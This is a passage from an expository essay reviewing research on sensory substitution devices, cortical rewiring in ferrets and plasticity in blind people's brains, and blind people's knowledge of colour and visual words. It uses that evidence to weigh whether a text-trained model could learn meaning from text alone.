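The trestle interpretation is what we would expect from Deroy and Auvray's account, since the participants interpreted the pattern using things they knew. But this doesn't show that they needed sight to interpret it differently. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* notes that blind people can experience the illusion by touch, and suggests that what these participants lacked was experience with flat pictures of scenes with depth.

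### How fine, how fast and how many

Researchers often use opticians' Snellen test to measure what a device can convey. The person says which way a letter E is pointing as the letters get smaller. A score of 20/200 means that the person has to be 20 feet from a letter that a normal eye could make out at 200 feet. The World Health Organization sets its threshold for blindness at 20/400.

In 2001, Sampaio and colleagues tested a device that delivers images to the tongue through a 12-by-12 grid of electrodes. Average acuity rose from 20/860 to 20/430 after nine hours of training, according to *Shape Discrimination Using the Tongue* (Vincent, Tang and colleagues, 2016). In *'Visual' Acuity of the Congenitally Blind Using Visual-to-Auditory Sensory Substitution* (2012), Striem-Amit, Guendelman and Amedi tested nine users of The vOICe who had trained for an average of 73 hours. Eight had been blind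 from birth and one from early in life. Their acuity ranged from 20/600 to 20/200, with a median of 20/360, and five of the nine scored better than the blindness threshold.

Striem-Amit and colleagues concluded that all nine users of The vOICe did better than users of the tongue device, but they used a figure of 20/860 for the tongue device. People reached 20/430 with that device after training. The vOICe's advantage over that result is much smaller, and its weakest users did worse.

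A Snellen score through a device measures how small a letter can get before the camera, the code and the listener together fail to identify which way it points, rather than the sharpness of an image in the user's mind. The pictures in this experiment had 25,344 pixels and covered a view 66 degrees wide, so each pixel spanned a little over a third of a degree. The smallest E was 15 mm high and a metre from the camera, which made it between two and three pixels high. Showing the three bars of an E and the gaps between them takes five rows of pixels, so the best user cannot have heard the bars separately. But a blurred E is still denser on the side of its upright, which a listener can use to work out its direction.

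Scores can also rise for reasons other than finer detail. Levy-Tzedek, Riemer and Amedi (2014), in *Color improves "visual" acuity via sound*, used EyeMusic, a device that turns shape, location and colour into musical notes. People scored better when the upright of the letter E was red and its bars were white. Magnifying the picture would also raise scores while narrowing the view, which is why Striem-Amit and colleagues did not allow zooming.

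The score doesn't include speed either. The nine users of The vOICe took about nine seconds per letter, with the sound playing until they answered. Nobody had asked them to hurry, and the letters were static images with only four possible answers. When the beginners taught by Moon and colleagues answered correctly, they took four to five seconds after the sound ended. The vOICe's one-second scan accounts for some of the nine seconds, so slow answers don't by themselves show that a user is decoding.

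Vincent and colleagues presented circles and squares to the tongue for half a second through a 20-by-20 grid. Sighted participants identified them correctly 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Another group reached only 58% after nine minutes of practice with feedback. Lines were easier, and four blind participants could tell vertical lines from left and right diagonals about 85% of the time before any practice. Earlier studies found much better shape recognition, but they gave people hours of training and more time to explore. The result shows that beginners get little from one brief, still pattern, but it doesn't show what an expert could do.

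Deroy and Auvray noted in 2012 that no study had shown users following or identifying several objects at once, as sighted people routinely do. They doubt that better hardware will remove such limits, because users' reading also stays restricted to a few letters at a time. This is the most ambitious and least secure part of their argument, because the skin and the ear carry less spatial detail than the eye, which alone could explain much of the gap. *Designing sensory-substitution devices* warns that conveying too much at once overloads a user's attention, which could happen whether the user is perceiving or decoding.

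### Why some people do better

Some of the variation among users comes from differences in the sense that receives the signal. Haigh, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *How well do you see what you hear?*, found that sighted beginners with more musical training tended to have better acuity with The vOICe. Blindness may also help some users. Chebat, Rainville and colleagues (2007), in *Tactile-'visual' acuity of the tongue in early blind individuals*, found no significant overall difference between 15 early-blind and 24 sighted people using the tongue device, but more of the early-blind participants were among the top scorers.

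### The case for perception

The strongest evidence for Bach-y-Rita's view comes from tasks that leave little time for deciphering. In *Seeing with the Brain*, he and his colleagues describe blind TVSS users who could hit a ball with over 95% accuracy as it rolled off a table. One blind worker inspected and assembled parts on an electronics production line, using a 100-point display pressed against his abdomen. People can also get much faster in a few hours. Vincent and colleagues cite a study by Ptito and colleagues in which blind people learned to tell which way a letter T on their tongue was pointing. After seven hours, their accuracy rose from chance to about 90%, and their response time fell from 40 seconds to 5.

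Some early users also spontaneously described objects in front of the camera. Deroy and Auvray object that philosophers have relied heavily on a single account by Guarniero, a philosophy student who trained on the TVSS. He wrote that he soon stopped feeling the vibrations on his back, but also that the objects had no depth and existed in an "ordered two dimensional space". Bach-y-Rita's group did report similar experiences in other users, but a change in experience is compatible with both perceiving and decoding. Fluent readers are aware of words and hardly notice the marks on the page, yet we don't consider reading a new sense.

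*Training-induced plasticity enables visualizing sounds with a visual-to-auditory conversion device* (Pesnot Lerousseau, Arnold and Auvray, 2021) tested whether listening with The vOICe stays purely auditory after training. The experiment adapted the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of ink when the printed word names a different colour. Thirty-two sighted adults had to identify which of four soundscapes they were hearing, each made from a line at a different angle, while a line they were supposed to ignore appeared on a screen. Half of them then trained with The vOICe for three hours before everyone repeated the task.

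| Trained group | Line matched the sound | Line differed from the sound | No line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.3% | 76.9% | 78.5% |
| After training | 92.7% | 87.5% | 92.0% |

After training, a line at the wrong angle made people worse at identifying the sound. The untrained group also improved with repetition, but the lines did not affect their performance. Pesnot Lerousseau and colleagues concluded that trained listeners process the sounds partly with mechanisms they also use for vision.

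That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is modest. In the direct test, the effect of the lines did not change significantly more in the trained group than in the untrained group (p = 0.07). The training also included hundreds of trials matching soundscapes to pictures on a screen, so the lines may have interfered because people had learned which picture went with which sound. Hearing still mattered, since participants with better hearing did better in training (r = 0.70). Participants also rated the experience of using the device 4.8 out of 5 for resembling hearing and about 3.5 for vision.

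Even a secure result would not favour perception over reading. The original Stroop effect occurs because practised readers can't help reading, so it is an example of a learned code becoming automatic. Such interference shows that the sounds have become connected to something visual or spatial, which should happen on either view. *Sensory Substitution is Substitution* offers a third possibility, that the trained user's experience is purely spatial and belongs to neither sense. It argues that any sense could in principle carry information about shape and distance, as a bat's sonar does.

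The recent studies don't settle whether using a device is perceiving or decoding, because Kucinkas and colleagues and Moon and colleagues studied sighted beginners. A better test would be to study expert users who were blind from birth, and check whether they make readers' mistakes with familiar objects and how they cope with kinds of object they have never encountered in any form. For now, the reading account describes the early stages of learning The vOICe well, but it is less convincing for an experienced TVSS user hitting a moving ball.

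### What success through a device would show

If the reading account is right, a blind person who recognises a cup through The vOICe is using sound to identify something they already knew from handling cups. Their success is then weak evidence that the sounds could have taught them what a cup is. Similarly, a child reading "dog" for the first time doesn't show that the child could have learned about dogs from print alone.

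A reader can learn what a glacier is without having seen one, because the description uses words they already understand. A device might extend a user's knowledge in a similar way. TVSS users who were blind from birth learned to judge depth from the size of an object's image, which touch alone would hardly have taught them, but they already had a lifetime's knowledge of objects, sizes and distances. A text-trained model has no earlier source of such knowledge, so success with a device gives limited support to the idea that the model could acquire meanings from text alone.

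## What the brain brings to the task

Evolution may have prepared parts of the human brain to deal with shapes, bodies or words before a person starts training with a device. If so, some of the user's success comes from that preparation rather than from what they learned by touch. But if the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, can learn from whatever signals reach it, a machine with a general learning method and enough data might succeed too. The best-known evidence that the cortex can learn this way comes from ferrets.

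### The rewired ferrets

Most signals from the senses reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. One part of the thalamus passes signals from the eyes to the visual cortex, and another passes signals from the ears to the auditory cortex. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on one-day-old ferrets to send signals from the eyes into the auditory part of the thalamus. The researchers cut off its normal input and removed the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where some nerve fibres from the eye normally end. Fibres from the eye then grew into the auditory thalamus. Its connections to the auditory cortex were still intact and now carried visual signals.

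Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, looked in the adult animals for an orientation map, a typical feature of visual cortex. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. In an orientation map, cells that respond most strongly to the same angle sit together, and in places this angle changes step by step around a central point, like the vanes of a pinwheel. When the researchers showed moving stripes to four rewired ferrets, they found an orientation map in the primary auditory cortex. The stripes produced no such activity in the auditory cortex of two normal ferrets.

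| | Normal auditory cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation map | none | present, less orderly | present |
| Pinwheel centres per mm² | none | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches of cells linked to a single site | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Individual cells in the rewired cortex were as selective for angle as cells in normal visual cortex. The long-range connections within the cortex (last row of the table), which the surgeons had not touched, had also come to resemble those in visual cortex, though their patches were larger and less regular. The pattern of incoming signals had therefore helped shape the wiring.

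The visual input did not shape everything. In MIT News' *MIT researcher finds that part of brain used for hearing can learn*, Sur said that input from the environment does not "write on a blank slate", and the article attributed the limits to genetic programming. The coarser map may have another cause. Sharma and colleagues note that most of the fibres that reached the auditory cortex's relay came from a different type of retinal cell from those that supply the visual cortex. Some of the difference may therefore come from the signal rather than the tissue that received it.

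A map doesn't show that an animal can see with it. Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested this in ferrets with only one side of the brain rewired. Each side of the brain handles the opposite half of the visual field, so the researchers could send a light to either side by choosing where to show it. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains the logic. The ferrets learned to go left when a light appeared to the normal side of the brain and right when they heard a sound. The researchers then showed a light to the rewired side. If activity in auditory cortex always seems like sound, the ferrets should have gone right, but they went left.

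The normal visual thalamus on the rewired side might still have handled the light, so the researchers also destroyed different parts of the pathway to check. Makin and Krakauer (2023) describe the results in *Against cortical reorganisation*. Destroying the visual thalamus on that side made no significant difference. Destroying the rewired auditory cortex greatly reduced responses to the light, but not to sounds. The ferrets therefore needed their auditory cortex to respond to lights on that side. They could also distinguish wider stripes from narrower ones through the rewired pathway, but less finely than through the normal pathway.

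The ferrets' choice shows that they grouped the new light with other lights. It can't show what the light was like for them, and they may have learned the grouping from earlier experience. They had grown up with one normal visual pathway, and objects moving across in front of them would have passed from the normal half of their visual field into the rewired half, giving them many chances to learn that the two halves showed the same things.

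Sarah Pallas's lab reports that later experiments found the change also impaired hearing functions in what remained of the rewired auditory cortex.

Auditory cortex does not seem to take over this kind of work when it merely loses its usual input. Makin and Krakauer discuss an experiment on three cats deafened eight days after birth. The experimenters temporarily switched off small areas of cortex by cooling them and tested whether the cats could still turn towards a light. Cooling the primary auditory cortex, the area that acquired a visual map in the ferrets, had no effect. Cooling a higher auditory area that normally helps to locate sounds almost abolished the deaf cats' ability to locate lights on the side opposite the cooled area, but didn't affect hearing cats. Cooling one visual area abolished this ability in both groups.

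So the higher auditory area in the deaf cats helped with vision but couldn't replace the visual area, and its new job, locating things by sight, was much like its usual one. The ferrets' primary auditory cortex did more for vision, but only after surgeons had routed signals from the eye to it.

### Bodies, letters and sentences in the blind brain

Nobody can do these operations on people, but brain scans of blind people raise the same question. Amir Amedi's group scanned people blind from birth who had trained with The vOICe for a long time. Soundscapes of human bodies activated the extrastriate body area, which responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people. Soundscapes of letters activated the visual word form area, which responds to printed letters and words. Bodies and letters both reach the listener as short sweeps of changing tones, so the areas seem to respond to what the sounds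 depict, not just to the type of sound.

An area can be active in two groups of people without representing things in the same way. Representational similarity analysis is a stronger test. Researchers present several kinds of thing, measure how easily each pair can be told apart from brain activity, and correlate the resulting table with one from another group. If both brains treat dogs as closer to cats than to hammers, for example, their tables will tend to correlate even if the underlying activity looks quite different. Makin and Krakauer cite a 2020 experiment by Mattioni and colleagues that used this method on a region low on the side of the visual cortex. Blind people heard the sounds of different kinds of object, while sighted people saw the objects or heard their sounds. The table from sighted people looking was more similar to the table from blind people listening than to the table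 from sighted people listening. Even in sighted people, though, the region carried some information about the sounds.

These results suggest that visual areas keep much of their usual organisation without sight. Other findings are harder to explain that way, because they involve tasks, such as parsing grammar, that have little in common with detecting an edge. *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which the occipital cortex, the largely visual area at the back of the brain, responded to spoken language in people blind from birth. This area responded more to meaningful words and to sentences with complicated grammar, such as "the boy that the girl chased fell", and people with stronger responses did better at grammatical tasks. It also responded to spoken arithmetic, and more strongly to harder problems. Similar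 language tasks don't activate these areas in sighted people.

### Three explanations

Amedi and others explain the results for bodies and letters by defining a cortical area by its task rather than its usual sense. On this account, an area's local circuits suit a certain kind of problem, such as working out shape or motion, and its connections link it to the parts of the brain that use the answer. The sense that supplies the information matters much less. For example, an area that responds to moving objects in sighted people responds to moving sounds and touches in blind people. The findings in deaf cats fit this account well, but those on language and arithmetic fit it badly unless these tasks have some hidden similarity to the usual tasks of visual cortex.

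Marina Bedny has made the more radical proposal that human cortical areas are "cognitively pluripotent" at birth, meaning that each could take on any of a wide range of unrelated functions, depending on the information it receives during development. In a blind baby, the visual cortex gets no signals from the eyes, so signals from areas for language and reasoning may dominate. If she is right, higher functions should involve the visual cortex more in people blind from birth than in people who became blind as adults. Xiao and colleagues report that studies of spoken language and mathematics have found this, though the age at which people became blind affects other changes less consistently.

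Makin and Krakauer think that both the ferrets and the blind have led researchers to overstate how much the cortex can change. They accept that experience strengthens and weakens connections. They deny that an area can acquire a function that it had no capacity for, which is what they think "reorganisation" should mean. To show that an area has reorganised, researchers would need to find a new input (or a new output, for areas that control movement), a new computation that the area doesn't normally perform, and evidence that both contribute to behaviour. Applied to the two main cases, the criteria give these results:

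| What reorganisation requires | Rewired ferrets | Higher functions in blind people's primary visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| A new input | Yes, supplied by surgery | Not shown, since a weak existing input may have become stronger |
| A new computation | An orientation map appeared | Not shown, since the tasks differ in too many ways |
| A role in behaviour | Yes for detecting light, not shown for the map | Not shown conclusively |

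The ferrets come closest, but the behavioural test didn't show that they used their new map, because detecting a light doesn't require cells that prefer particular angles. Makin and Krakauer conclude that auditory cortex was applying a generic ability, detecting a signal, to a new input. They note that Sur's own group had suggested that the primary areas of different senses may perform similar operations. The primary visual and auditory areas both receive their signals in the same layer and amplify them through similar circuits. Nobody knows whether a visual map would have formed if the surgeons had sent the signals to the prefrontal cortex, which is organised differently.

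Their argument depends on how broadly one describes a computation. If "detecting a signal" counts, a new input can never produce a new computation, because every sensory area already detects signals. But the ferrets' auditory cortex did acquire a new computation if the term includes "responding to edges at 45 degrees". The test with wide and narrow stripes required more than detection, but not a preference for particular angles. A more direct test would be to train rewired ferrets to tell horizontal stripes from vertical ones and check whether they still could after losing the rewired cortex.

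The evidence from blind people is harder to interpret because researchers can't remove cortex to see what happens. They can only disrupt it briefly with magnetic pulses, a method called transcranial magnetic stimulation. In a 1997 experiment, stimulating the visual cortex at the back of the head doubled blind readers' braille errors compared with sham pulses directed into the air. It also disrupted reading more than stimulating the area responsible for movement and touch in the reading hand. Makin and Krakauer are wary of this result because an area that had merely joined in processing touch shouldn't matter more than the touch area itself. They also note that the effects of repeated pulses spread through the brain. The result is less odd if the visual cortex was helping with language rather than touch. In a later experiment, stimulating it also disrupted blind people's processing of word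 meanings, roughly as Bedny's account would predict.

Children blind from birth, some as old as 12, can see something immediately after surgeons remove their dense cataracts. The surgery should have achieved little if other functions had taken over their visual cortex. These children are also susceptible to the Ponzo illusion, unlike the blind people who heard the figure through a device. Since the children had hardly any experience with pictures either, inexperience is a less convincing explanation for the blind people's result. However, some light may have reached the children's eyes through the cataracts and trained their visual system a little. Makin and Krakauer answer this objection by citing fish whose visual circuits developed without any activity to shape them, but a fish's visual system may depend less on experience than a child's does.

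### Where the dispute stands

Xiao and colleagues accept the three criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, and they don't claim that blindness meets them. But they doubt that stronger existing inputs can explain why some parts of the occipital cortex respond selectively to particular tasks. They study functional connectivity, which measures how closely activity in two areas rises and falls together.

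The task-based account predicts that these relationships will be much the same in blind and sighted people. Bedny's account predicts that blind people's visual cortex will be more closely tied to areas for language and reasoning. Researchers have found both patterns. In the area that responds to faces, connectivity predicts which spots respond most, and a statistical model built from one group's data works for the other. Blind people's visual cortex also has stronger ties than sighted people's to a language area in the left frontal lobe. Patches there that respond to language connect most strongly with frontal language areas, and those that respond to arithmetic connect most strongly with areas that deal with number.

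Such patches may be less specialised than they look. When researchers compared hard and easy versions of several tasks in the same blind people, the same parts of the occipital cortex responded to difficulty in every task. The visual cortex might be contributing something general, such as sustained effort. But as Xiao and colleagues point out, an experiment that only compares hard with easy can't show whether an area also distinguishes between kinds of content. Many earlier studies did compare kinds of content, but their language and arithmetic tasks may have differed in difficulty too.

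The visual cortex's connections to the frontal lobe seem to exist before blindness could have created them. In infants, the secondary visual cortex is more strongly connected with the prefrontal cortex than with the areas for other senses and movement. Newborns' visual areas are more like those of adults blind from birth than those of sighted adults. This suggests that some of the difference between blind and sighted adults comes from how seeing changes the brain, not only from how blindness does. The early connections also mean that input from the frontal lobe isn't new in Makin and Krakauer's sense. It is still unclear whether visual cortex does something new with that input.

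A recent experiment suggests that the visual cortex may respond to single words through the same process in blind and sighted people. People blind from birth and sighted people heard 20 concrete words and read them in braille or print while a scanner recorded their brain activity. Separate ratings described how alike the named things were physically and how alike they were in more abstract ways. In both groups, activity patterns in the visual cortex reflected physical similarity but not abstract similarity, and the patterns were about as similar between the groups as within them. Knowledge about the physical properties of things may therefore feed back to visual areas in both groups, but more strongly in blind people. This counts against the idea that the visual cortex of blind people has become a general language area. It doesn't explain the responses to grammar or arithmetic, which the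 experiment did not test.

Some researchers think that in blind people the visual word form area processes the sounds or meanings of words, not their shapes. If so, the area could respond to letters in both blind and sighted readers but do different things in each group. The imaging of people using The vOICe is therefore good evidence that the brain sends information about letters to a particular place, but weaker evidence about what happens there.

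These findings favour an intermediate view, in which cortical areas have some bias from the start, probably through their connections, and the input they receive influences what they become. Bedny's strong claim that an area's possible functions are unrelated has less support, although nobody has yet explained the results on grammar and arithmetic without a similar claim.

### The argument for one learning algorithm

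Writers on AI have often cited the ferrets, sometimes along with people who see through a display on the tongue, as evidence that the whole cortex learns by a single method. Mind Hacks had similarly asked whether the differences between the senses are built into cortical areas or result from a "general purpose learning algorithm" working on different inputs. Jacob Cannell developed the idea in "The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine", a 2015 essay on the forum LessWrong. He contrasted it with the view that evolution has built many specialised modules into the brain, each with its own algorithm. He argued that the brain learns nearly all of its important abilities, and that neural networks trained on data are a good model of how it does so.

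Extended to text-trained models, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Auditory cortex can learn to process visual signals.
2. The cortex therefore uses a general learning method and not a separate method for each sense.
3. An artificial neural network can also learn by a general method.
4. Such a network could therefore learn about the world from any channel that carries enough information, including text.

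The ferret experiments partly support this. Cells in auditory cortex became selective for angle because of the signals they received, with no known special preparation for vision. That makes it more plausible that a network with nearly random weights could develop useful internal structure from regularities in its data. But the experiments don't show that any piece of cortex can learn anything, since they involved two primary sensory areas with similar circuits, and the result was less orderly than normal visual cortex.

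The final step has a bigger problem, because the ferret experiments show that a brain can process visual information in an unusual place, not that a learner can do without it. Surgery changed where the ferrets' visual signals went, but not what sort of signals they were. Light still formed an image on the retina, neighbouring points in the scene still tended to excite neighbouring cells, and the image still moved when the animal did. A sensory substitution device changes more, because the signal passes through skin or ears, but the signal still depends on the current scene. Text replaces the signal with words that somebody chose. "The cup is on the table" leaves out how far away the cup is, what it would look like from the left and everything else the writer didn't mention.

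Cannell allows that the newborn brain has built-in systems for learning and reward, a rough layout and some simple circuits. A text-trained model has an architecture that engineers designed and a rule for adjusting its weights, but it has no hunger, pain or body to protect. Someone could accept everything Cannell says about the cortex and still think that human learning depends on what the rest of the brain treats as good or bad.

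The brain may bring to the task an existing link between eye movements and hearing. *The Sound of Vision Project* (Jóhannesson, Balan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which people pointed towards sounds. Their average error was about 8 degrees when they turned their eyes towards the sound, and about 15 degrees when they had to keep their eyes still. People blind from birth performed much like sighted people, so eye movements seem to help people locate sounds even if they have never seen. The link may be innate, though people could also learn it over a lifetime of turning their head and eyes together.

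The senses also seem to help one another develop. In another experiment that Jóhannesson and colleagues discuss, people heard three sounds from different directions and judged whether the middle one was closer to the first or the last. Sighted people did well, while people blind from birth did no better than chance, although they were about as good as sighted people at telling which of two sounds was farther to the left. Results on blind people's spatial hearing vary a lot between tasks, so this result needs caution, but it suggests that seeing where sounds come from helps most people develop an accurate sense of auditory space, and that hearing alone may not fully make up for not seeing. If a working sense can depend on another sense to develop fully, a system with only one kind of input may miss things that it could in principle have learned from that input.

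None of this rules out learning from text, because text, unlike light, isn't raw data. People with evolved brains and several senses wrote it, and they had already picked out the objects, causes and dangers that mattered to them. A model may therefore benefit somewhat from that preparation without having the brain that produced it. People who learn about sight through conversation are in a partly similar position, but they also have an evolved brain.

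## What people born blind know about colour and sight

Someone born blind usually learns that grass is green only from what other people say. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* that colour has no counterpart in touch or hearing. A blind person can feel that a ball is round but not that it is red. Blind people must therefore learn much of what they know about colour from language, so their position is closer to a text-trained model's than a device user's is.

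Blind people are still in a different position, because they have felt heat, tasted strawberries and asked questions when something puzzled them. If someone tells them that red is a hot colour, they know what heat feels like. Their knowledge of colour shows how much language can tell people about a sense they lack when they have several others.

### Kelli and the verbs of seeing

In 1985 Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman published a study of Kelli, a girl blind from birth. At four, when someone told her to "look", she held out her hands to examine something. When someone asked her to stop her mother from seeing an object, she hid it in her pocket. So she understood that looking meant one thing for her and another for her mother. She knew that physical things have colours, which only eyes can perceive, and she could say that her dog was golden, milk was white and grass was green.

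Landau and Gleitman proposed that children learn words like "look" and "see" partly from grammar. English speakers say "look at" but not "see at", and "I see that it's raining" but not "I look that it's raining". A child who notices this has a clue that looking is something people do and seeing is how they find things out.

Kelli's behaviour doesn't show how detailed a blind person's understanding can become. In *There's more to "sparkle" than meets the eye*, Bedny, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2019) asked 25 people blind from birth and 22 sighted people to rate how similar 2,041 pairs of verbs were in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. The survey took each person six to eight hours over several weeks. Another 266 sighted people each rated part of the list, and the researchers combined their answers into a reference set. If never having seen changes what these verbs mean to people, the blind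 group should match the reference set less well than the sighted group. The researchers measured the match as a correlation, where 1 would mean that two groups ranked the pairs in exactly the same order.

| Verbs | Blind group and reference | Sighted group and reference |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing, such as "peek" and "stare" | .81 | .84 |
| Giving off light, such as "sparkle" and "glow" | .93 | .91 |

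Blind and sighted people both separated long, intense looking ("stare", "gawk") from brief looking ("peek", "glance"). They also arranged verbs about light by how strong and how steady the light is, placing "flash" near "blaze" for strength but near "twinkle" for unsteadiness. The task was sensitive enough to detect some differences between the groups. Blind people agreed with one another more than sighted people did about verbs of touch and sound, perhaps because blind people use these verbs more in conversation.

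Other senses can also detect strength, steadiness and duration. Someone who has heard a steady hum and a series of clicks has experienced something like the difference between glowing and twinkling. Colour is a harder test because nothing in hearing or touch is related to red the way orange is.

Bedny and colleagues review earlier experiments on colour words in which blind people, on average, reproduced the colour circle. They judged red to be similar to orange, orange to yellow, and so on round to violet, which they judged similar to both blue and red. But their answers varied more than those of sighted people. Some blind people reproduced the whole circle, while others gave answers far from the usual pattern. Language can therefore teach someone how colours relate to one another, but less dependably than sight does.

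Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025) note in *Learning about color from language* that many people blind from birth share sighted people's associations between colours and adjectives, such as red with "hot" and blue with "cold". In *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found that early-blind people also judge red to be heavier than yellow, but to a lesser extent than sighted people.

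### What animals look like

Words for colours may be easier to relate to one another than to particular things. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) gave 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people cards naming 30 animals, in braille or print. The participants sorted the cards into piles of animals with similar shapes, then did the same for skin texture and for colour. The researchers counted how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile, and correlated the groups' counts. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each kind of similarity into words, giving higher scores when people used fewer different words to describe their piles and agreed more on which ones.

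| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Ease of putting into words |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | .81 | .11 |
| Skin texture | .77 | .17 |
| Colour | .35 | .47 |

Of the three features, blind people did worst on colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink, black, grey and brown animals, but the blind group's sorting showed no such piles. Colour is the easiest of the three to describe, so blind people should have done best on it if they had learned about animals mainly by remembering descriptions.

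Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people infer much of an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that an ostrich is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings, even if no one has ever described one to them. Colour is harder to infer this way than shape or texture, since animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

The participants' mistakes fit this account. Half of the blind group thought that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do, and 30% thought the same of elephants, but 90% knew that pigeons have feathers. Asked which of a parrot, a giraffe and an ostrich had the most different shape, 65% of the sighted group chose the parrot, while 63% of the blind group chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. On one question, inference worked better than looking. Most of the blind group (55%) correctly said that sharks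 have scales, which are too fine to see easily, while most of the sighted group said that sharks have skin.

Kim and colleagues could not entirely rule out an explanation that goes back to Locke. A sighted person who hears that polar bears are white can connect "white" with remembered white things, but a blind person can only connect it with other words. This might make the fact harder for a blind person to remember, however often people mention it. They reply that blind people learn a good deal about colour. But Locke's idea could still explain why blind people find it harder to retain the colours of particular things than general knowledge about colour.

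### Which colour and why

*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes an experiment that Judy Kim and other members of Marina Bedny's group reported in 2021. They asked 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people for the usual colour of 54 things, and how likely two things of the same kind were to have the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, compared with nearly all of the sighted ones. But the two groups gave similar answers to the second question, with both expecting two strawberries or two stop signs to match and thinking it less likely that two books would.

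The participants might have heard people talk about strawberries and stop signs, so the researchers also invented an island with unfamiliar objects. They described a green gem called an Enly, which the islanders used for power, and a yellow device called a Kanpa for spraying chemicals in the home. Participants had to guess whether the next Enly or Kanpa would be the same colour. Again, both groups expected natural things, and manufactured things whose colour served a purpose, to be more consistent in colour than manufactured things whose colour didn't matter.

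The two groups also gave similar reasons for the colours of familiar things. For things like stop signs, about half of each group appealed to convention and a quarter to visibility. For natural things, roughly a third of each group said that's just how they are, and about as many described a process, such as photosynthesis making plants green. Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022) reports that one blind participant thought polar bears were black, and explained that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. The participant was wrong about the bears but understood that colour affects how much heat a surface absorbs.

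A person can therefore understand what colour is for without knowing what colour a banana is. People can also know an object's colour but make little use of it. Kim and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which people judged how similar common objects were. Blind people took colour into account less than sighted people did, even when they knew the objects' colours.

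### Finer differences

Three studies from 2025 looked for differences that similarity ratings might miss. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, Mamus, Speed and colleagues (2025) asked 30 Turkish speakers who were blind from birth or early in life, and 30 who were sighted, to explain words using only gestures, with six seconds for each word. The words named 20 animals, 20 things people handle, such as spoons, and 19 things they don't, such as bridges. Blind people were as likely as sighted people to gesture for things they handle, but less likely to gesture for animals or things they don't handle. They were also less likely to draw an outline in the air or to act as the animal.

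Some of this may reflect how people learn to gesture rather than what they know about bridges, since people who have never seen others trace shapes in the air have had less chance to pick up the habit. But the same participants also listed features of each thing, and the two groups' lists had a lot in common but differed in the details, especially for animals. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, another study from Bedny's group, found something similar in ratings of meaning. Blind and sighted people disagreed more about pairs of birds or mammals, such as a crow and a dove, than about pairs of places, such as a swamp and a bay.

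For *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, Speed, Poort and colleagues (2025) asked 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers to rate from 0 to 5 how strongly people experience 100 things through each of six senses. Both groups rated sight highest overall, and their ratings for sight did not differ significantly (4.09 for blind participants and 4.36 for sighted participants). Blind participants rated touch higher than sighted participants did (3.35 compared with 2.74). The researchers asked about "people" in general because they expected blind participants to answer 0 for sight if asked about themselves. The ratings for sight therefore show that blind people know how others experience something like a butterfly, but not that they think of it visually themselves.

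Blind children seem to learn visual words later than sighted children. Campbell, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers*, used parents' reports to compare 36 blind toddlers with 72 sighted ones who had vocabularies of the same size. The blind children said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see". They may have found these words harder to learn or had less use for them. Blind adults seem to catch up on many such words, as the verb ratings show, but they have had decades of conversation to do so.

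### Word patterns or reasoning

Researchers agree that blind people get much of this knowledge from language, but they disagree about how. One explanation is that learners pick up which words tend to occur in similar contexts. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019) argued for it in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, a reply to the study of animals. They used programs that learn by predicting which words surround a given word. Each word ends up as a list of numbers, called a vector, and words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them,

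cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

which is 1 when they point the same way. To find out whether the program has learned that sharks have skin, one can check whether "shark" is closer to "skin" than to "feathers", "fur" or "scales".

Although these programs have no built-in ability to reason, the similarities between their vectors for animals correlated with how people had sorted the cards, and the programs could classify animals by skin type well above chance. Their similarities for verbs about light, such as "twinkle", correlated .63 with blind people's ratings and .59 with sighted people's. Lewis and colleagues also found that word patterns carry information about which animals belong together. Blind people would need this information before they could infer anything from an animal's kind.

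Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) replied in *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* that they had never denied the importance of language. They claimed that language mostly conveys what kind of thing an animal is and how kinds relate to appearance, and that people infer the rest. They pointed out that blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the program on every measure. The program also made mistakes that people never make, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. It matched people on shape but not on texture, although blind and sighted people agreed closely on both.

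A third group, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), questioned the evidence that blind people don't learn from descriptions. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, they searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for colours applied to the same 30 animals. For 23 of them, the colour mentioned most often was not the typical one. People talk about white elephants more than grey ones, because listeners who can see don't need to hear that an elephant is grey. Only a quarter of the descriptions gave an animal its typical colour. Blind people might therefore remember descriptions well and still get colours wrong. Kim and colleagues had found that colour is easy to put into words, but this doesn't mean that people often do so.

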